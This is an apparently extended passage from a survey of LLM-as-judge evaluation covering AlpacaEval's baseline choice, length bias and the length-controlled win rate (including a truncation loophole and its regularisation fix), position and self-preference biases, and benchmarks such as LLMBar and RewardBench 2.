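Against the weaker baseline, Alpaca's win rate was 11 points higher than text-davinci-001's. Against GPT-4 Turbo, both models lost almost every comparison, and the difference disappeared. The judge also changed, so the baseline may not explain the whole effect.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, isolated the effect of the baseline. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they ranked the models using all pairs. They then ranked them again using only the comparisons with a single baseline model, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the baseline.

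They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, like the Spearman correlation. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.818. Out of 231 pairs, about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma and 21 with o3.

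The worst baseline, o3, was also the strongest model in the set. Models in the middle generally made good baselines, while those near the top or bottom made poor ones. A very strong baseline wins too often to separate the other models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all of them, so those comparisons did little to show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. The share of informative comparisons was 45% with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the best baseline by this measure.

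This waste limits the differences a test of a given size can detect. Suppose one model does better than another in 55% of the informative comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a test needs 617 informative comparisons, which means about 1,010 prompts with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750 prompts and AlpacaEval has 805. The AlpacaEval maintainers had earlier found that 150 instructions were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but those models differed much more in performance. The calculation applies only roughly to AlpacaEval, because version 2's probabilities can register smaller differences than the five possible verdicts in the Arena-Hard study.

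The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised the rank correlation (tau) with Chatbot Arena by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when all pairs were compared.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern on AlpacaEval's instructions. They used five open-weight models as judges and did not test GPT-4 Turbo, but the explanation does not depend on a particular judge. It suggests that AlpacaEval's baseline suited some periods better than others. In early 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was near the top, and even Claude 3 Opus scored only 29.0% against it. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, three of 23 models scored above 50%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash highest at 71.7%. The strongest models of 2026 would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo on most instructions, which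 would make it too weak a baseline, whereas in early 2024 it was too strong.

For a leaderboard, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline from the middle of the models being ranked and checking it on a small sample first. For two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair directly. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats DPO would have the judge compare replies from a model trained with each method, instead of comparing each model with GPT-4 Turbo.

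### Agreement with people

The maintainers used about 20,000 human judgements from 16 crowd workers to test whether a model judge chooses as people do. In 17,701 of these, workers compared replies from 22 models with replies from text-davinci-003. The other 2,596 cover about 650 pairs of replies, each judged by four workers.

Each pair has four human judgements, so a model can be compared with a single person. The maintainers checked whether one worker's choice matched the majority of the other three, then tested the model judge the same way.

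| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Cost of 1,000 comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1) | 69.2% | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (apparently version 2) | 65.7% | $4.30 | 4 minutes |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | $300 | 10 hours |
| Always choosing the longer reply | 62.2% | nothing | none |

The documentation lists the second row under the name of a different judge, but the low price and short time fit version 2. Zhao and colleagues quote a higher figure for version 2, 68.5%, from the project's website. With about 650 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 3.7 points, so the safest reading is that both judges matched the majority about as well as one crowd worker did.

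That is a modest standard, since guessing would give 50% and choosing the longer reply gives 62.2%. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the workers. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair 14.6% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the workers. Yet GPT-4's most common verdict differed from the workers' most common verdict on 28.4% of the pairs.

The judge ranks models more reliably than it judges single pairs, because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of instructions. Across the 22 models, the win rates from GPT-4 and from the workers had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. But errors that consistently favour one kind of model do not cancel out, and the workers may make some of the same errors. The maintainers noticed that the workers, too, often valued length and lists above factual accuracy.

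This evidence is also narrow. The replies came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the comparison of rankings used the version 1 judge. The workers gave only an overall preference, so their answers cannot show how reliably a judge notices when a reply breaks a word limit.

### Related tests and their costs

MT-Bench, from 2023, is one of three other model-judged tests that often appear alongside AlpacaEval. It consists of 80 short conversations with two questions each, and the judge usually grades each reply from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with a baseline. Zhao and colleagues note that MT-Bench distinguishes poorly between preference-trained models.

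Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, many of them technical. The judge compares each reply with one from a baseline model and chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. The original baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*. Version 2.0 added 250 creative writing prompts. WildBench takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Liu and colleagues describe its mix of instruction types as more balanced than AlpacaEval's or Arena-Hard's.

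Liu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that judging one model cost about $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4o as the judge and a shorter prompt, Arena-Hard cost about $2. At the crowd workers' rate, 805 human comparisons would cost about $240. These figures exclude the cost of generating the tested model's replies, which IFEval also needs. Ten dollars is trivial for a single test, but a team that tests 200 versions of a model during training would pay $2,000 for AlpacaEval and nothing for IFEval's checkers.

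### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard is no longer updated. Klu reports that its last update was on 27 December 2024, so it contains no models from 2025 or 2026. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the same date for the project's latest change. A small software update in August 2025 added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but scores from that judge are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

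The final ranking is also a poor guide to which models were best in 2024. Three of the five highest regular entries use versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and have length-controlled win rates of 75% to 79%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o in July 2024. Other developers submitted all five entries, and the maintainers had not verified them.

AlpacaEval is now used mainly as a set of instructions and a procedure that researchers can run themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the instructions in 2026. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, includes AlpacaEval with the original GPT-4 Turbo judge but without the length-controlled win rate. Neither is evidence that developers still report AlpacaEval scores when they release new models. Klu recommends Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena as better maintained alternatives.

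## Length preference and the length-controlled win rate

Model judges tend to prefer longer replies, so a developer can raise a model's AlpacaEval score by making its replies longer, without improving the model. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by adding a sentence to the prompts. It asked the model either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

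GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline, had a win rate of 50.0% without the extra sentence, 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. That 41-point range is wider than the 26-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and the far weaker Alpaca 7B. The request could also change the ranking. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when told to be detailed, enough to overtake Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 18.3% without the extra sentence.

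### The correction, term by term

The length-controlled win rate estimates what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, so Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same curve that Chatbot Arena uses. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a positive sum more and a negative sum less.

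The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is a number for the tested model minus a number for the baseline. It measures how much the judge generally prefers the tested model's replies to the baseline's, after allowing for the other two terms.

The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the length of the tested model's reply minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the reply is longer by one standard deviation, tanh is 0.76. It is 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so extra length soon adds very little. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model.

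The instruction term, (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. If the baseline is weak at programming, for example, many models will beat it on programming tasks. The number γₓ describes the instruction's difficulty, and the ψ numbers describe how much that difficulty matters for each model. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

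Once the regression has found these numbers, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term) over the 805 instructions.

Suppose a model's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, the model term is −0.4, and the instruction term is 0. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61.

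| | Sum of the terms | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| With the length term | −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21 | 55% |
| Length term set to zero | −0.4 | 40% |

The model appeared slightly better than the baseline only because it wrote more. If its reply had been shorter by one standard deviation, the length term would have been −0.61 and the prediction would have been 27%, but the corrected figure would still be 40%. On a second instruction with an instruction term of +0.5, the corrected figure would be logistic(0.1), or 52%. If these were the only two instructions, the length-controlled win rate would be the average of the two corrected figures, 46%.

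The correction keeps the symmetry of the raw win rate because all three terms are zero when the baseline is compared with itself and change sign when the two models are swapped.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of the instructions from all the models together. They then fit the remaining coefficients (model, length and ψ) for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

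The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's longer replies with its shorter ones. If the model's replies are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term hardly varies, and the regression cannot separate it from the model term. The corrected score can then still include part of the advantage of writing more.

### What the correction changed

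Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the same replies that they had collected with the requests for brevity and detail:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
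| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The improvement for the other models is less clear. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still gained 12 points from a request for detail, compared with 14 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained slightly more than before. But their corrected scores are higher, so the gains are proportionally smaller. Some of the remaining difference may also reflect real quality, because a model trying to be concise can leave out something useful.

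On the March 2024 leaderboard, models with short replies benefited most from length control. The June 2023 GPT-4's replies averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. With length control, the older model's score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. Mistral Large rose ten places and Claude 3 Opus rose five.

The biggest losses in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Snorkel's model, for example, averaged 2,616 characters per response, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, costing it eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer responses, although the lengths alone cannot show that anyone did so deliberately. The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

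### The truncation loophole

Because the correction compensates models for short replies, a developer could try to exploit it by cutting most of a model's replies to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The cut replies would lose and the intact ones would win, so a simple regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

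Dubois and colleagues tested this with truncated replies from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the correction raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This lowered the truncated set's score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary entries.

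The penalty therefore narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. A stronger penalty would narrow it further but would also leave more of the length effect in every model's score.

### Two simpler corrections

AlpacaEval's users had suggested two other methods. One, the length-balanced win rate, splits the instructions by whether the tested model's reply is longer or shorter than the baseline's, then averages the win rates of the two groups. For example, a model might score 60% on the 700 instructions where its reply was longer and 30% on the 105 where it was shorter. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%, because both groups count equally.

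The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. It is easy to compute, but it can't be read as an ordinary win rate. For instance, two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on two kinds of manipulation. The first column below shows the standard deviation of scores across the concise, ordinary and detailed replies, adjusted for the size of the scores. The second shows how many points the truncated set gained over its raw win rate.

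| Method | Variation with requested length | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |

The length-balanced method probably does so badly on truncation because a few intact replies can make up most of the "longer" group. If they nearly always win and the truncated replies nearly always lose, the average of the two groups approaches 50%. The length-normalised method resists truncation better than the regression, but Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it reduces the effect of requested length more and its score can be read as a win rate.

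### Is length a bias or part of quality?

AlpacaEval's maintainers originally left length uncorrected because the people in their data also preferred longer replies. Li and colleagues found that length influenced Chatbot Arena votes too, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on users' votes that also controls for length. Hu, Song and colleagues examined 14 public preference datasets in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) and found that the chosen replies were generally longer than the rejected ones.

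A longer reply may contain more information, so Hu and colleagues tested whether AlpacaEval's judge responds to information or only to length. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's reply three times in a row, the tripled reply won less than half of its comparisons with the ordinary one. Replies full of broad, unrelated detail also did worse than ordinary replies.

In another test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote replies in several ranges of length, and the judge compared them with the model's ordinary replies, which average 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% for replies averaging 146 words to 71.2% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67.0% for those averaging 913. The judge therefore strongly favours thorough replies over brief ones, though extra words don't always raise the win rate.

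People may favour thorough replies even more than model judges do. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with people. It used about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 2,780 replies from BigGen Bench, where people grade replies against detailed criteria. Its statistical model treats a judge's score as the rescaled human score plus the effects of features such as length. The effect of length was negative for every judge in both datasets, so when people value two replies equally, these judges tend to favour the shorter one. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern.

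This result and that of Dubois and colleagues can both be right, because a judge can prefer longer replies and still prefer them less than people do. Removing the judge's preference would then take its verdicts further from human ones, a risk that Maia Polo and colleagues point out. But their evidence is observational, so features that accompany length could explain part of the effect. The differences between judges and people were not statistically significant on technical prompts, although that sample was smaller.

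The main argument for the correction is that developers can exploit the judge. Length is a useful sign of quality as long as replies are longer only when they contain more substance, but it stops being useful once developers lengthen replies to raise a score. Dubois and colleagues also believed that human preferences would have been harder to exploit.

Hu and colleagues' data cast doubt on that last point. They recruited 25 people who work on language models in the technology industry and had them judge the same comparisons as GPT-4 Turbo. The tested models wrote concise, detailed and "enhanced" replies. The prompt for enhanced replies asked for rich detail, relevance and logic.

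| Replies | People | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | People, with a baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
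| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |

The first column shows that people responded to a request for detail roughly as strongly as the judge did. The raw win rate was closer to people's verdicts than the corrected one in all six rows, and in three more for Qwen1.5 72B. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

That conclusion goes too far, because the length-controlled win rate isn't meant to predict what people choose when the replies differ in length. A fairer test uses what people choose when the lengths are similar, which the last column shows. Hu and colleagues matched each tested reply with a baseline reply in the same length range, such as 200 to 400 words. They call this version of the test AdapAlpaca.

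The corrected win rate is closer to the last column than the raw one in six of the nine cases, including all three for GPT-4 Turbo. But it is much too high for concise replies from the other two models. For Llama 3 70B it is 25.7%, while the win rate from human judges was 7.2% even against an equally brief baseline. For Qwen1.5 72B the figures are 31.0% and 8.6%. Those replies apparently lost for reasons other than their length.

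Even this test is inexact, because AdapAlpaca changes the baseline's length to match the tested model's, while the regression estimates what would happen if the tested model matched the baseline's length. AdapAlpaca also assumes that GPT-4 Turbo writes equally well at every length, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

### Stating the length in the prompt

Both methods assume that replies should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, argues that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop, so GPT-4 Turbo's usual length is not necessarily the right one.

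*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also shows that developers can still influence the corrected score through length. When a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits was given different limits on AlpacaEval's instructions, its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The best limit brought it level with the stronger Mistral Medium. This is only one model, but the figures above for Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4 show even larger changes.

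The proposed alternative is to put the length into the prompt. A length-instructed version of AlpacaEval works as follows:

1. For each instruction, take the ordinary replies of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest one becomes the baseline, and its length becomes the limit.
2. Ask the tested model to answer the instruction within that number of words.
3. Count the words. If the reply exceeds the limit, it loses automatically.
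4. Otherwise, show the judge both replies and the original instruction, without the limit, and record its preference as usual.

The test uses 802 of the 805 instructions because the other three already state a length. It combines the two approaches to measuring instruction following by using a checker to test the length constraint and a judge to compare the replies that pass.

These are some of the results, next to the ordinary length-controlled win rates. The last column divides the length-instructed win rate by the share of replies within the limit, to show the win rate among the replies the judge evaluated.

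| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Replies over the limit | Length-instructed win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 32.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

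Llama 3 70B comes first on the length-instructed test, although it is far behind GPT-4o on the ordinary one. In the last column, which covers only replies within the limit, the models rank in the same order as on the ordinary test, so the change in order comes entirely from replies that exceeded the limit. This comparison is rough because each model kept to the limit on a different set of instructions.

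The length-instructed test makes padding risky, but it doesn't remove the judge's preference for length. The judge isn't shown the limit, so a model may still gain by using nearly all the words allowed. The penalty is also severe, because a reply one word over the limit scores the same as one twice the permitted length. The test covers only upper limits in a fixed wording, not requests such as "at least 100 words".

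### Length preference in newer judges

Recent measurements disagree about whether newer judges still have this preference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of replies from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero. They conclude that length preference has become much less of a practical concern since 2023.

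Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a more direct test with 50 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was a version of the other, padded to nearly three times its length without new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer reply minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. All five judges in this experiment also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues:

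| Judge | Preference for padded replies (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With 50 pairs, each of Soumik's scores has a margin of error of up to about 0.28. The preference for padding is therefore clear for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the other three scores could be due to chance. In a second experiment, Soumik cut 25 thorough replies to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete reply in at least 88% of the pairs, so even those that didn't favour padding usually chose the longer reply when it was more useful.

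Soumik's padded pairs are better evidence of bias than the correlations, because they vary length while holding the facts constant. In ordinary pairs, the replies differ in other ways as well as length. The correlations also don't show that the preference for length has declined, because the oldest judges that Norman and colleagues tested, from spring 2024, already scored close to zero, and the 2023 studies measured the preference differently. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used one prompt for the judges and switched off the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

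Judges that handle images or speech also tend to prefer longer replies. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text on pairs of replies with the same meaning, one wordier than the other. Adding words affected the judges more than reordering the replies did, and some strongly favoured the wordier version. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge of spoken replies preferred the longer one in pairs that people had rated as ties.

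The judges in *AudioJudge* nevertheless ranked the tested models much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Ties made up only about a fifth of the pairs, and no model benefited in particular from the preference for length. A model would benefit if its developer trained it to give longer replies and other developers did not do the same.

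## Other errors that model judges make

Length is not the only thing that sways a model judge. Researchers have measured four other errors, which are easy to confuse because several can contribute to the same wrong verdict. In the photosynthesis example, a judge could go wrong in these ways:

- It favours a reply because of its position, for example because it comes first.
- It favours a reply because the judge itself, or a related model, wrote it.
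- It favours a reply that sounds polished over one that is correct.
- It doesn't notice that the clear reply has 130 words and nine commas.

### Preference for a position

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies from 15 models with a baseline's replies. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and the researchers discarded the pair if the verdict changed. They discarded 58.3% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval's instructions and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's.

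They suggest two causes: some replies were too similar for either to be objectively better, and on other pairs the judge was unsure and effectively guessed. But guessing cannot fully explain the AlpacaEval figure. Even a judge that guessed independently each time would give conflicting verdicts on only about half the pairs, so the order itself must have influenced some verdicts.

The figures also don't describe AlpacaEval's judge, because the study used GPT-4o with a short prompt from earlier research. AlpacaEval's judge outputs a probability, so it can give each reply about half a point when it rates them about equally.

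The order of the replies matters much less when one is clearly better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one reply follows the instruction and the other does not. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on about 91% of these pairs when the order changed. Falcon-180B, a weaker judge, did so on only 12% with one prompt.

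Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In one method that Zeng and colleagues tried, GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders and resolved any contradiction. Its consistency rose from 91.8% to 97.5%, but its accuracy stayed at about 83%.

AlpacaEval shuffles the order of the replies, and Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair in both orders. Suppose that a judge decides 60% of pairs purely by position. On the other 40%, it prefers model A's reply to the baseline's 80% of the time and model B's 60% of the time. With shuffled orders, each model wins about half of the pairs decided by position:

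| | Wins decided by position | Wins decided by quality | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% × 0.8 = 32% | 62% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% × 0.6 = 24% | 54% |

The models stay in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so more prompts are needed to detect it. Without shuffling, the error would be much larger. With a judge that favoured the first position, A would score 92% if its replies always came first and 32% if they always came second.

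### Preference for the judge's own replies

Dubois and colleagues tested self-preference by having three judges rank the same five models on AlpacaEval's instructions. The table gives each judge's win rates for four of the models. It omits the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, because its score is always 50%.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
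| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, nearly 13 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. But Mistral Large also scored every other model except the baseline higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so part of that difference is general leniency. Claude's lead over Mistral Large is more informative. It was 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15.1 when Claude was and 2.0 when Mistral Large was, so each model did better relative to the other when it was the judge.

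The table also gives some evidence that judges favor models related to them. Mistral Large led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 7.7 points when Claude was the judge, but by only 2.5 when GPT-4 Turbo was.

All three judges nevertheless put the five models in the same order. Even Mistral Large ranked itself below Claude and GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. They call this work preliminary, and five models of such different strength are easy to rank. A shift of five or more points could easily reverse the order of two nearly equal models.

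The table also cannot show that the preference is a mistake. A judge may favor its own replies because it applies the same standards when writing and judging, and those standards may be sound. Settling this would require human verdicts on the same replies.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in reward models, which developers usually make by further training an existing language model. For *RewardBench 2*, they collected replies from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on different language models rank them. Reward models ranked replies from their own underlying model, or from its relatives, higher than other reward models did. Differences in quality cannot explain this, because all the reward models ranked the same replies. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the comparison was limited to reward models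 trained on the same data.

### Style over substance

In one of two experiments on style with Arena-Hard's prompts, Feuer and colleagues asked four model judges, released in 2023 and 2024, for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the tested models, the style score had an average Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The results were very similar for all four judges.

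That correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge may rate a reply's style highly when it has already chosen that reply.

The other experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed the replies. Feuer and colleagues altered all of their highest-scoring model's replies in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the replies | Loss of score |
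|---|---|
| Repetitive wording without unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge lowered the score about seven times as much for sarcasm as for a false statement. Feuer and colleagues argue that the false statement should have lowered it more, since a rude answer can still help and a wrong one misleads. However, the sarcasm was a larger change, because it ran through the whole reply while the error affected a single fact. The judge may also have missed the error, in which case the small penalty reflected a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style.

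More recent judges can often detect factual errors. In one part of RewardBench 2, a judge sees four replies to a question and must pick the only accurate one. Claude Opus 4 chose correctly on 82.7% of prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 75.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, two other language models labeled the replies for accuracy, so errors that models share could affect both the labels and the verdicts. The test also doesn't deliberately make the wrong replies more attractive, so it cannot show whether these judges would still choose the accurate reply if it were less polished.

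### Replies that look better than they are

LLMBar tests whether judges value substance over style. Of its 419 pairs, 100 come from existing collections of ordinary replies. Zeng and colleagues built the other 319 to be adversarial, so that the reply that fails to follow the instruction tends to look better.

The largest adversarial group uses pairs of similar instructions. For example, one instruction might ask how photosynthesis works and another how to care for a houseplant. A weak model answers the photosynthesis question, and a stronger source provides a polished answer to the houseplant question. The judge sees both answers with the photosynthesis question and should choose the weak model's answer, because the other is off topic.

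Zeng and colleagues kept only the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges usually got wrong, then checked and edited them by hand. On a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts chose the same reply 95% of the time.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Adding rules to the prompt, such as giving priority to whether a reply carries out the instruction, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%. The best method, in which GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a list of criteria before comparing the replies, reached 82.8%. But asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered the score from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the explanations often focused on the superficial strengths of the more attractive reply.

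Three older reward and preference models chose correctly on only 31% to 38% of the adversarial pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the polished replies misled these models.

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) later tested 38 language models as judges on LLMBar and two other sets of pairs with human labels. On the adversarial pairs, o1-mini scored 88.6%, GPT-4o 84.5% and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B 83.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 36.4%, but it was at a disadvantage because the pairs had been selected to fool a closely related model.

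Liu, Shi and colleagues also found that the wording of the judge's prompt mattered. These are GPT-4o's results with a plain prompt that includes rules, and with the prompts from three popular tests:

| Prompt | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with rules | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 95.5% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
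| AlpacaEval | 94.0% | 70.2% | 83.7% |

With AlpacaEval's prompt, the same judge got about 30% of the adversarial pairs wrong, roughly twice as many as with the plain prompt. On MT-Bench, AlpacaEval's prompt scored about four points higher than the plain prompt, though with only 200 pairs this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because MT-Bench's labels record experts' overall preferences, while LLMBar's record only which reply followed the instruction. A prompt that matches general preferences well may therefore be poor at detecting replies that don't follow instructions.

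### Precise instructions, with labels from checkers

In most LLMBar pairs, the worse reply does the wrong task. RewardBench 2 has a subset that tests judges on replies that do the right task but break a constraint. Each of the subset's 160 prompts combines a real user's question with a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Each prompt comes with four replies, only one of which meets the constraint.

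The labels come from checkers, and Malik and colleagues also inspected every example by hand to make sure that meeting the constraint had not made the reply worse. It is unclear whether a poor reply that obeys the constraint should beat a good one that doesn't, as with the clear and empty replies about photosynthesis, so they took all four replies from the same model. When the four are about equally good, choosing one that breaks the constraint is clearly an error.

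| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (a reward model) | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

With 160 prompts, each score has a margin of error of up to about 8 points, but all these judges still clearly fell short on constraints that a program can test. Claude Opus 4 identified the accurate reply twice as often as the one that followed the instructions. The comparison with checkers isn't entirely fair, because the checkers that made the labels would score 100% by definition, even on any replies they labeled wrongly.

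### Verdicts on single constraints

In both LLMBar and RewardBench 2, judges choose the best reply. Whether the choice is correct doesn't show whether the judge recognised every violation. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked judges about each constraint separately. They collected 6,011 replies to 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints per instruction. Where the original data included checkers, those provided the labels, and trained students labelled the rest.

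Wen and colleagues report an F1 score for broken constraints and another for constraints that the reply met. For broken constraints, it combines the share of all violations that the judge found (recall) with the share of its reported violations that were real (precision):

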